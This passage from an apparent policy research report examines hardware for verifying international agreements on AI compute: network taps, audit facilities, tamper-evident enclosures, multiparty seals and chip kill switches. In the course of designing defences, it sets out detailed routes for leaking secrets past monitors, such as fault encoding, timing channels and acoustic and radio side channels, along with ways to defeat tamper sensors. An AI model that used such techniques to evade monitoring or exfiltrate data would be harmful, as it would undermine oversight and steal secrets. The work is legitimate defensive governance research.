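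Both sides must still trust the part that compares the outputs, but for a tap this part can be very simple. If the example cluster sends 200 million packets a second and each hash covers 150 of them, the tap produces about 1.3 million hashes a second. A circuit that compares all 256 bits of a hash at once would then have to run at about 1.3 MHz, close to the clock speed of the Apple IIe. A majority vote needs five basic logic gates for each bit, or 1,280 in total. The parties could make such a circuit from transistors large enough to inspect, so the 6502's lesson applies most directly to this part.

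Voting among processors helps an interlock less, because an interlock forwards the accelerator's data as well as signing claims about that data. If the processors must agree on every byte, the circuit that compares their outputs has to keep up with the full traffic and needs an enclosure that both sides trust.

Voting also fails if the processors share a flaw or receive the same false data. Cankaya notes that turning the light in a fast network cable into bits takes a sophisticated signal processor, so each voting processor would need its own receiver from a separate supplier. There is little practical evidence yet on how independent the devices would be. One research design that Cankaya cites spreads work across several untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA.

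### Whether to keep looking for a shared chip

Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to developing general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He wants a system that the parties could install within weeks or months, whereas securing a processor's supply chain takes years, even when only one government has to trust the result. The system would rely on cross-checks like those in the tap instead of a chip that both sides trust.

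Ilhan and colleagues would instead combine many imperfect checks and apply the strictest ones to the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral authorities would do the verification, and chipmakers would share data in ways that protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues also think rivals could trust an advanced chip that they built together, but they expect intense resistance because leading designers and foundries would have to expose trade secrets.

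The two camps are closer than this suggests, since Harack and colleagues also propose cross-checks between untrusted devices. They differ mainly on how long the parties can wait and whom they can trust in the meantime. Cankaya's plan suits the United States and China better than a state with no chip industry, which would have to borrow an ally's processor. The Oxford plan would serve more countries, but it needs a neutral authority, which Petrie and colleagues think would be very hard to find.

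Cankaya has the stronger case for a first agreement between two powers that make their own chips, because the nuclear researchers needed a shared device for a much easier task and never got one accepted. Layered manufacturing checks would still be worth having, since each side has to be confident in its own processors and few chip supply chains lie within one country.

Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab lists Ilhan, Harack, Petrie and Cankaya among its members and affiliates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which hosts the lab, expected it to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026, but the lab had apparently not done so by early December.

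## Keeping the module from leaking the host's models and data

In the tap design, the verifier trusts the processor because the verifier built it. The host therefore has a rival state's computer inside its data centre, reading traffic that may include model weights, code and customers' messages. The audit facility contains more of the verifier's computers, which handle complete jobs. Cankaya considers this a dealbreaker unless the host can confirm, at all times, exactly what enters and leaves these devices.

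### Routes out of the data centre

A dishonest verifier could get secrets out in several ways:

- The agreed output: its device could send stolen data in place of a hash, or the verifier could ask questions whose answers add up to a secret.
- Timing: the device could send some hashes slightly early and others slightly late, to spell out a message.
- The light in the fibre: small changes in wavelength or polarisation could carry data that an ordinary receiver ignores.
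- Deliberate faults: the device could break down whenever the next bit of the secret is a 1.
- Stray physical signals: radio waves, sound or the power cable could carry data past the monitored fibre.
- People: inspectors and guards could remember what they see or carry something out. Cankaya suggests teams from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

The host needs much stricter limits on leaks than the verifier does. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how a host might smuggle results past the taps, and would tolerate a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would take more than three years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. Some secrets are even shorter. Whether a particular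 military project uses the cluster is a single bit, so Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from the audit facility could matter.

### Releasing a verdict instead of data

The host's first protection is that the audit facility is in its own data centre, so confidential records never leave, even in encrypted form.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts inspection by software with older arms control, which relied on people looking at sensitive things. Both sides can read every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps and sends only what they agreed, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget. OpenMined (a nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea by running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on protections built into commercial chips, and Harack doubts that these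 would withstand attack by a great power.

Even a bare verdict can leak information through its timing. The Princeton team's warhead detector stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, so a quick result would suggest a strong source. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the device wait until an agreed time to display its result. An audit facility needs the same rule, because a long rerun suggests a large model or a long answer.

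A hash can also reveal the data it was computed from if that data is easy to guess. In the nuclear design, the host adds 208 bits of its own choosing to the 288-bit secret template before the device computes the public hash. Otherwise, an inspector could try plausible templates until one produced the same hash. A tap that hashed every packet separately would have this problem too. If a packet held one token and the verifier could predict the rest of the packet, it would have only about 152,000 possibilities for a model with a typical vocabulary, and a computer could try them all in under a second. Hashing 150 packets together makes guessing much harder, but a verifier that already had a copy of a file might still confirm that the file had passed through. The host could prevent this by adding a secret random string to each group before hashing and storing the string with its records. The string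 should go only into the hash, since random data in the outgoing traffic would give the host somewhere to hide messages.

### Checking every signal the module sends

The host also has to make sure that the verifier's device sends only what it should. For a network tap, the splitters and the host's relay make this possible. The host compares its copy of each hash with its own calculation, and the verifier's processor checks a copy of what the relay sends on. The relay resends the bits with a new laser, which removes any hidden changes in the original light. Sending the hashes in batches or at random times also removes any message hidden in their original timing.

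The relay should hold each hash until the host's comparison succeeds. If it forwarded hashes first and the host checked them afterwards, a dishonest processor could send a 256-bit key in place of a single hash. The host would discover the theft, but the verifier would already have the key. Holding the hashes briefly wouldn't delay customers' traffic, which takes a different path. The audit facility already holds back its verdicts in this way.

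Some information also has to travel inward, such as the verifier's choice of which hashes to check. An ordinary network cable carries data both ways, so a cable for incoming requests could also carry stolen data out. Cankaya would use a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light detector. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The host puts splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for any light going the wrong way.

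One-way links are also a standard way to protect a secure site from outsiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines them with strict separation between parts of the system, and concludes that operators could build such a site with proven technology if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

The host can also limit what the tap sees by encrypting traffic all the way to its servers, so that the tap hashes encrypted data and never handles readable text. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host store the keys and give them to the audit facility only after it has stopped using them. A host that chose its own keys could hide messages in them, so the researchers suggest that the two sides' devices might generate the keys together by coin flip. But both devices would then know the keys, and the verifier's device could read the traffic.

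### How much a fault can reveal

Even if the host blocks every output that fails its check, the verifier can still extract a secret by rigging the device to produce wrong outputs, a problem that Cankaya takes from earlier work by Yen and Joye. The verifier would program the device in advance to fail on a certain day if the next bit of the secret is 1, and to work normally if it is 0. If the host blocks an output that day, the verifier learns from its absence that the bit is 1. To everyone else, the failure would look like an ordinary breakdown.

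Equipment also breaks down, so the parties can't treat every fault as spying. Cankaya proposes a fault budget, an agreed rate of faults above which the parties would investigate, but doesn't suggest a number.

Suppose they tolerate 100 faults a year and each reveals one bit. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so stealing it would take 80 billion years. But after one year, only 28 bits of a 128-bit key would still be missing, which leaves about 270 million possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. A 256-bit key would last until the third year.

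One bit per fault is the minimum, because the verifier may also learn something from which output failed. If the device can spoil any k of N outputs, the number of different patterns it can produce is N! / (k! (N − k)!). The verifier can give each pattern a different meaning, so the faults can carry

log₂ [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] bits.

The tap for the example cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces about 42 trillion hashes a year. The figures below compare a tap whose faults are visible hash by hash with a device that releases one report a day.

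| Faults a year | One bit per fault | Verifier sees which daily report failed | Verifier sees which of 42 trillion hashes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | about 63 bits | about 430 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | about 305 bits | about 4,000 bits |

In the worst case, 100 faults a year could leak fifteen 256-bit keys, although stealing the model at that rate would take 2 billion years. A sensible budget would therefore limit how much information faults can carry as well as the number of faults. Releasing results less often and hiding which item in a batch failed would both help. The host could also change its keys frequently. At one bit per fault and 100 faults a year, a key used for a month would leak only about 8 bits. However, an old key that had fully leaked could still decrypt traffic that the verifier had intercepted earlier.

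Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding fake failures to mask messages that a host might send through real ones. The host could do the same to mask messages from the verifier's device, but if the verifier expects some hashes to be missing, it is harder to notice when the host suppresses evidence. Cankaya and colleagues list how much leakage from failures and repeated attempts is acceptable as an open question.

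### When the verifier chooses the questions

A device that works perfectly can still reveal a secret if the verifier can choose the questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers an outsider's questions about them. A dishonest outsider could extract an L-bit key with L questions by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on.

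Rowstron limits the outsider to about 40 questions a session, with four possible answers: true, false, unsure and error. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so a session can reveal at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

This protects a 256-bit key for one session, but four sessions would be enough to extract it. The limit therefore has to cover the whole life of the secret, and the host must add up what different inspections reveal. Rowstron also suggests giving every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, and uses a simple filter to block any response other than the four permitted ones, because a cleverly worded question might trick the AI auditor into saying more. For a treaty, the cross-checked computers in the audit facility would have to enforce these limits, because Rowstron's own system relies on a commercial chip's protections.

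Numerical answers use up the budget faster. *AuditLock* (2026), which studies audits of synthetic data, tested how many exact numerical answers an analyst needs to recover a set of secret labels. A standard method needed as many answers as there were labels, but a method that also used the labels' known range recovered all of them with 60% as many, or 480 answers for 800 labels. A limit based on the best attack known today could therefore be too high if someone finds a better one. *AuditLock* recommends retiring an audit once the number of exact answers reaches about half the number of labels. Rounding the answers or adding noise to them makes an audit usable for longer.

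The verifier can also craft the data it supplies to extract information it isn't meant to have. Harack and colleagues describe comparing a state's declared power grid with another state's estimate of it, which could help expose undeclared data centres. If the comparison were badly designed, the verifier could craft its estimate so that the results revealed the location of every major power user.

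With a fixed list of questions, the verifier can't use one answer to design the next. It also makes most answers predictable, and a predictable answer carries little information. If a proportion p of jobs fails a check, each verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

For an honest host with a 0.1% failure rate, the verdicts reveal about 0.011 bits each, or 34 bits over 3,000 checks. If the verifier could choose questions with an even chance of either answer, the same number of checks would reveal 3,000 bits. A joint coin flip could select the jobs at random, which would protect the host by preventing the verifier from repeatedly checking one customer or project. The verifier would then need another procedure for following up a suspicion.

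A completely public list would cause problems for the verifier. Harack points out that a host can prepare a model to pass tests it knows in advance, and that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The parties could instead agree on the form of the answers and the number of tests, and keep some of the contents secret. The host should then set the limit as if every secret question were as revealing as possible.

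### Physical signals that bypass the fibre

None of these checks helps if the device can send data without using the fibre. MIRI's survey lists experiments on the main routes. Researchers have sent 100 kilobits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only the radio waves from ordinary memory chips, and 17 megabits a second through about 6 centimetres of steel using ultrasound. Power lines can carry several megabits a second, and cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals.

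The proposed defences combine a steel enclosure with filters on the power cables, gaps that stop sound from travelling through solid parts, and a tank in which cooling water falls through air. Jammers add radio noise, and sensors check for signals that shouldn't be there. The jammers can switch off for brief, unpredictable moments so that the sensors can detect signals more easily. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks they protect.

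These defences rely on a basic limit on communication. If B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and SNR is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise, the most data a channel can carry each second is

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR).

Keeping a channel with a billion hertz of bandwidth below 1 kilobit a second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, which MIRI considers achievable. But a host that wanted to limit leaks to one bit a day would need a signal about another 86 million times weaker. Cankaya answers that the audit facility may be as small as three racks, so the host can guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

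Some of the defences could themselves help a spy. MIRI wants the verifier to control the jammers and sensors, because a dishonest host would otherwise weaken them. But the verifier would then have an antenna pointed at the host's racks and a transmitter nearby. Well-encrypted data looks like random noise, so the host couldn't tell whether a jammer was transmitting stolen data. Cankaya would let the sensors send the verifier only an alarm, but false alarms could carry a message, so their number would have to be limited too.

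Power meters could also leak the host's data. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal a model's data under some conditions, even when the chip's confidential-computing protections are on. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings. A host could therefore let an on-site classifier use the detailed readings, and release only the classifier's result.

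### Whether any added device weakens a secure site

A host could reasonably object that installing any foreign device is riskier than installing none. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists tampered cables, cooling equipment and power systems among the ways to plant a backdoor. It also says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions. Harack and colleagues concede that verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information, which gives attackers more routes to try.

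They reply that verification also brings money and attention to security, and might leave a site better protected than it would otherwise be. Rival teams could develop the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. They also note that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state, so a well-guarded module may add little risk at such a site. This argument is much weaker for a military site with no outside connections, where the module might be the only route by which data could leave.

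Cankaya's reply, which is more specific to the tap, is that an attacker who took complete control of it would still have to get the data past the host's copy of the output and the relay. This is a good defence against the theft of a whole model, but it is less convincing for short secrets, because protecting them depends on a fault budget that nobody has set. The audit facility is riskier than the tap, since its programmable computers handle readable data and each new site is another place where something could leak. A single shared facility would be easier to guard, but the host would then have to send its secrets out of the building.

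So far, the case for the complete system rests on designs and calculations. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to defeat their device. MIRI, whose survey was based on three weeks of research, expects governments to want experts to try to defeat a prototype before trusting its defences. Cankaya and colleagues also have yet to work out how to install the audit computers securely, how to power them, and whose device should feed data and code into the facility.

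## Enclosures and seals applied by several parties

A host that can't falsify a module's readings may still be able to separate the module from the accelerator. It could move the accelerators to another building and leave the module monitoring an idle machine, or open the case and run a wire around the interlock. An enclosure has to keep the two together and show whether anyone has been inside, while letting through power, data and a lot of heat. Petrie and Aarne expect a module added after manufacture to be easier to separate than one built into the accelerator's chip. The cases and cables of network taps need the same protection.

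### Four ways to detect an intruder

A passive seal is a label, wire loop or coating that changes irreversibly when someone disturbs it. A good seal contains a random detail that is hard to copy, such as a pattern of glitter set in resin. The party that applies the seal photographs the pattern and later compares the seal with the photograph. A passive seal uses no power and transmits nothing, so the host has little reason to worry about it. However, nobody learns of a break-in until the next inspection, and a seal on the door won't show that someone cut through a wall.

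A conductive mesh covers the entire enclosure wall. A fine conductor winds back and forth through the material, and a circuit inside monitors its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading, and the circuit can respond within milliseconds. Mesh is an established way to protect small devices that hold cryptographic keys, but it is hard to extend to a whole server, and technicians can't open it and seal it again.

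Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried to solve both problems with radio waves. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the received signal depends on where each part is. The system records a reference signal while the case is known to be intact, and compares later signals with it. Each measurement is a sum:

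measured signal = reference + drift + effect of tampering + noise.

The system raises an alarm when the difference from the reference exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than ordinary noise and the drift caused by temperature changes and moving fans, but low enough to catch a small intrusion.

To test this, a robot pushed metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected needles 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. In a running server, it detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over ten days. The system can have blind spots, because the waves don't reach every part of a crowded case equally well. It also needs constant power and has to treat any interruption as a possible break-in. After a repair, staff can close the case and record a new reference.

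A determined attacker could build a copy of the case, practise on it and transmit a signal that hides the needle's effect. To counter this, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). The panel has 2^64 possible patterns, and an attacker who doesn't know the current one can't predict the signal.

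They also tried narrowing the radio band from 7 GHz, which could interfere with other users, to 20 MHz. With the full band, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 test positions. With a narrow band and a fixed pattern, it missed the needle at 77% of them. With 50 random patterns at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%. The researchers could improve detection by choosing a pattern that weakened the received signal. Two governments could avoid the problem by agreeing to allow the wide band.

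A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in an object. If the object is the enclosure's wall, damaging the wall destroys the key, and the module can no longer decrypt its data or sign claims. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies foil walls with two layers of 16 copper electrodes. A circuit measures differences in capacitance where the electrodes cross, which gives 128 values and up to 560 bits of unpredictable information. A hole 0.3 mm wide destroys two electrodes and about 80 of those bits. An ordinary mesh needs a battery to detect tampering while the power is off, which shortens the device's life. The foil needs no battery because the device measures it and recreates the key at each start.

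Heat changes the measurements this method relies on. In one set of tests, warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted some readings by more than 11 times the typical measurement noise. The device has to correct small errors, or an honest host could lose its key on a warm day. But if it corrects too much, it will also correct the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues designed an error-correcting code to tolerate the small errors while still detecting a drill. In simulations, it gave 100 bits of security against a drilling attack, which means an attacker would have about 2^100 possibilities to try.

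Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so a running device would need active sensors as well. The key also passes through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker with very fine probes might read it there. If the parties are rival states, whoever takes the first measurement could keep a copy of the readings and compute the key without the wall, so each party would have to supervise that measurement or add its own layer of foil.

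| Method | What it detects | When it detects a break-in | Constant power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive seal | Someone opening the sealed joint | At the next inspection | No |
| Conductive mesh | Drilling or cutting anywhere in the wall | Within milliseconds | Yes |
| Radio | New or moved objects inside the case | At the next radio measurement | Yes |
| PUF wall | Damage to the wall, even with the power off | When the device next derives its key | No |

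### From a single chip to a whole data centre

Harack and colleagues consider enclosures of every size from one chip to an entire data centre. A larger enclosure leaves fewer walls to check and requires less redesign of the equipment inside. But each break-in exposes more accelerators, and technicians need to get inside more often.

The figures below are for a site with 100,000 of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, each producing up to 1,200 watts of heat. They assume four GPUs in a tray, 72 in a rack, 50 racks in a room, and 48 hardware failures a day across the site.

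| Enclosure | GPUs exposed by one breach | Heat from those GPUs | Enclosures needed | Failures inside each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 100,000 | one in about 6 years |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 25,000 | one in about 17 months |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | about 1,400 | about one a month |
| Room | 3,600 | 4.3 MW | 28 | nearly two a day |
| Data centre | 100,000 | 120 MW | 1 | 48 a day |

Some faults clear after a restart, so technicians would have to open the enclosures less often than the last column suggests.

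A wall around a single chip exposes the least, and the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. But the chip's cooler normally presses against its surface, and a wall between them would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A),

where P is the heat flowing through it, t its thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. One of the foils that Garb and colleagues describe is about 0.3 mm thick. Suppose only a third of that is polyimide, the plastic between the copper layers, which conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Pushing 1,200 watts through the roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon in a B200 would then take a difference of about 375 °C. The enclosure would need a very different material, or would have to go around the cooler as well.

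If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to carry heat through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the case, with a radio sensor checking the foam's shape. Liquid pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the wall.

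They would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, so it would need to contain spare accelerators. If a quarter of the failures in the table permanently disabled a GPU, a rack sealed for three years would lose about nine of its 72. NVIDIA's NVL72 could tolerate these losses fairly easily because its GPUs communicate through central switches. Google's TPU accelerators are connected in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

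Harack and colleagues see the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, as a useful unit to enclose. Developers already organise their work around pods, so a gateway at the edge of one could support claims about complete training steps or answers. Harack and colleagues would leave at least a few feet around each pod to make stray signals harder to pick up. An inspector would watch repairs, but it isn't yet clear how much this would slow the operator down.

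A pod's boundary can also limit what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that the chips would have to exchange to take part efficiently in a bigger training run.

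For military users, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the hardware in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and close the container, and the host could then take it anywhere. The verifier wouldn't know the location but would receive regular signals confirming that nobody had tampered with the contents. If the signals stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

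Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative. A verifier could trigger an electromagnetic pulse or even a minor earthquake, and locate the container from the time its sensors registered the event. If a chip failed, the host would also have to choose between a trip back to the facility and living with the fault.

When the enclosure is a whole data centre, the parties compare the building with its plans and watch its doors and staff. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access and access controls that outsiders could verify. Repairs are easy at this scale, but they give a dishonest host an excuse to send people to the accelerators many times a day.

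*Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, argues for relying more on the building because noticing a break-in is much easier than preventing one, especially in a data centre that many parties monitor. The boxes inside would then not need to be perfect, and technicians could open them for maintenance. This depends on the parties taking serious action when they notice a breach. The parties could also put sealed racks inside a guarded building, so that an intruder would have to get past both.

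### Each party applies its own seal

Suppose the host, the verifier and a third state want to seal a rack. They could do it as follows:

1. All three inspect the open rack and agree on what is inside.
2. They close it, and each puts its own seal across every opening, so that nobody can open the rack without disturbing all three.
3. Each party photographs its seals, or stores the secret key if they are electronic, and takes the record home.
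4. At an inspection, each party checks its own seals against its own records, using its own equipment.
5. If a technician has to open the rack, all three parties attend and start again from the first step.

If the verifier's seal is intact, the verifier knows, without having to trust the chip vendor, the host or the third state, that nobody has opened the rack without defeating that seal. The host also benefits from its own seals, which could reveal whether an inspector had hidden a spying device in the rack.

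An intruder can escape everyone's notice only by defeating or replacing every party's seal. If each seal has an independent 50% chance of revealing a break-in, the chance that at least one of the three does so is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

But if all three parties buy the same commercial seal, one trick may work on all of them, and the chance could stay at 50%, so the parties should use different designs. Harack and colleagues apply similar reasoning to electronic monitoring: if several sensors have separate roots of trust, an intruder has to fool all of them, because any one could reveal the attack.

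Even three perfect seals cannot show what happened before the parties closed the rack, so they won't detect a backdoor installed at the factory. They also won't detect someone cutting through the enclosure wall, so the parties need to be able to examine every surface or line it with mesh.

A broken seal shows that it was disturbed, but not by whom or what happened inside. Because each party checks its seal alone, a party could also falsely report a mismatch. To make this harder, each party could give the others a hash commitment to its reference photograph when it applies the seal. In a dispute, it could then reveal the photograph and prove that it hadn't substituted another. However, this wouldn't show whether the party had damaged its own seal.

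Accidents would cause disputes as well. Suppose each of three parties puts one seal on each enclosure, and 1% of seals are accidentally damaged each year. A site with about 1,400 sealed racks would have around 42 false alarms a year. If the parties sealed all 100,000 chips separately, the site would have 3,000.

### How well the barriers resist attack

Most of the public evidence comes from devices much smaller than an AI rack. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, has four security levels. At levels 3 and 4, a device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Staat and colleagues describe an Amazon device at level 3 that has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card at level 4, has a mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors.

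In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. According to HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines*, the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines was the first cloud-ready server to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-2, an older version of the standard. This suggests strong protection can cover a whole server, but a rack of 72 B200s must also shed at least 86 kilowatts of heat.

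The lack of publicly known attacks doesn't show that these devices could withstand an attack by a state. Manufacturers reveal little about how the devices work, partly because secrecy makes an attack harder. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Secrecy would protect a jointly built module less, because both sides need to know how it works.

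They also report that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They still consider seals and cameras worth using, as nuclear inspectors do, because tampering with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would probably be difficult. Layers of different defences would make it even harder.

Some companies are developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post for one of them, TamperSec, jonathan h describes a product that prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The job involves designing sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a mesh-like design. Cankaya and colleagues (2026) also cite TamperSec's work, but neither source gives test results.

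The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, calls for shielded rack enclosures, controlled entrances, and accelerators that can protect a model during a physical attack. AI companies that buy this equipment could therefore fund technology that a treaty could use. But a treaty would need the equipment to guard against the owner of the racks as well as the outsiders a company wants to keep away.

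Cankaya's system therefore also requires guards, access controls and inspections, so that seals or PUFs aren't the only defence against tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures, and ideally making the devices tamper-proof too, though they expect this to be difficult.

Sampling can make up for imperfect seals if the host has to open many enclosures. Suppose inspectors check a random 5% of the site's 1,400 racks and recognise half of the break-ins they examine. They would have about a 92% chance of catching a host that had opened 100 racks, but only a 12% chance if it had opened five. The 360 GPUs in those five racks, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could reach a limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. There are too few network taps for sampling to protect them, so the parties would have to watch every tap continuously.

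## Shutting down or only reporting when tampering is detected

A sensor that detects drilling within milliseconds helps only if the module then responds effectively. The module could record the event for the next inspection or destroy the accelerators before the intruder reaches them. A harsher response is harder for a cheating host to ignore, but it does more damage after a false alarm and gives outsiders more power over the host's computing.

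### Six possible responses

| Response | What happens after a break-in | Can the rack return to service? |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Inspectors find a record at their next visit | Yes |
| Alarm | The module alerts the parties immediately | Yes |
| Missing "all OK" signal | The parties notice that a regular message has stopped | Yes, once they know why |
| Key erasure | The module can no longer sign claims or decrypt data | Yes, with new keys |
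| Refusal to run | The accelerators stop or slow down | Yes, once the parties reauthorise them |
| Permanent disablement | The accelerators no longer work | No |

An intruder might cut the power before tampering with a device, so the log needs to record more than sensor readings. Aarne and Petrie would have each device also record when it was switched on and off, and require its owner to explain any gaps at the next inspection.

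An alarm can reach the parties sooner, but the host controls the cables and could block it. If each module instead sends a signed "all OK" message at set times, blocking a message alerts the parties, who investigate any module whose message doesn't arrive. To hide a break-in, the host would have to forge the messages, which requires the module's signing key.

Ordinary faults would silence some modules too. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Many such faults wouldn't stop a module's signal, but if even a small share did, they would keep investigators busy.

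Erasing the keys stops an intruder from reading encrypted data or signing false claims. But the accelerators still work, so a host that no longer cares about certificates loses little.

A refusal to run affects the accelerators directly. The parties can't rely on sending a "stop" command, because the owner could block that too. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permission. The chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each of which works as follows:

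1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block halts the circuit it controls.

The host can't reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number each time. Each block would control a small but essential function, such as routing data, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100.

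An external module could apply a simpler version of this. A guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path could stop passing data when its licence expired.

A refusal can also be partial. O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting only one capability, such as memory transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND design in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

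### Ways to disable an accelerator for good

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy an accelerator when someone breaks in. In one, capacitors could store charge during normal operation and release it into critical parts of the chip. This takes fairly simple circuits and no change to the chip, so it could work with existing accelerators.

Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage reaches them. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only with a certain pattern of open and closed connections, so closing them all would ruin it. The third option, nanothermite, is a still-experimental reactive material that would sit on the chip's surface and burn through the chip.

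As a stopgap, Petrie and colleagues suggest erasing the memory that holds the accelerator's start-up code. A PUF wall would have a similar effect if its key encrypted the firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker needs only one readable copy of the firmware to restore every disabled accelerator, and one employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

The chip maker has to build antifuses and Petrie's security blocks into the chip, which takes years and requires the help of a company like NVIDIA, which publicly opposes kill switches. The verifier must also trust the vendor again, this time that its chip contains no way around the lock. Capacitors avoid this, but they are easier to find and disconnect because they sit outside the chip.

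No one can fully test a destructive response on an accelerator that has to stay in service. Aarne and Petrie would trigger it on a random sample of finished devices. The parties would then have to assume that the rest behave the same way, including after years in a hot rack.

### Why a promise about the future needs more

Petrie and Aarne argue that the right response depends on whether the host is reporting what it has done or promising what it will do. Their argument about past use runs like this:

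1. The verifier wants to know whether the host's records of past computing are complete and genuine.
2. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors which modules someone has opened, so they know which records to doubt.
3. A covert adversary won't open many modules, because it expects inspectors to find the traces.
4. Tamper evidence is therefore enough.

The argument about future use starts from a different kind of host:

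1. A promise is worth most when the host no longer wants to keep it.
2. A host that has decided to break its promise openly doesn't mind leaving traces.
3. If nothing stops it, this host can open the enclosure, remove the module and use the accelerators freely.
4. The promise therefore binds the host only if a break-in disables the accelerators before the host can remove the rule.

Scher and Thiergart describe a self-destroying chip in much the same terms, as a tamper-evident chip with enforcement built in.

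The argument about past use is incomplete because it considers only whether the records can be trusted. An intruder may want to steal a model, and finding a broken seal six months later won't undo the theft. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the module to delete its data and keys as soon as it detects tampering when confidentiality is at stake. An agreement that covers only past use still needs this response if the module handles the host's secrets.

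The argument about future use is logically stronger, but it depends on demanding engineering. The tamper response has to work faster than an attacker who has studied it, on nearly every device, after the host has stopped cooperating.

### When a state breaks the agreement openly

Suppose a state with 10,000 racks, each holding 72 accelerators, announces that it will no longer respect a limit on training. If the modules only report, the other parties find out at once, but the state can keep using all 720,000 accelerators.

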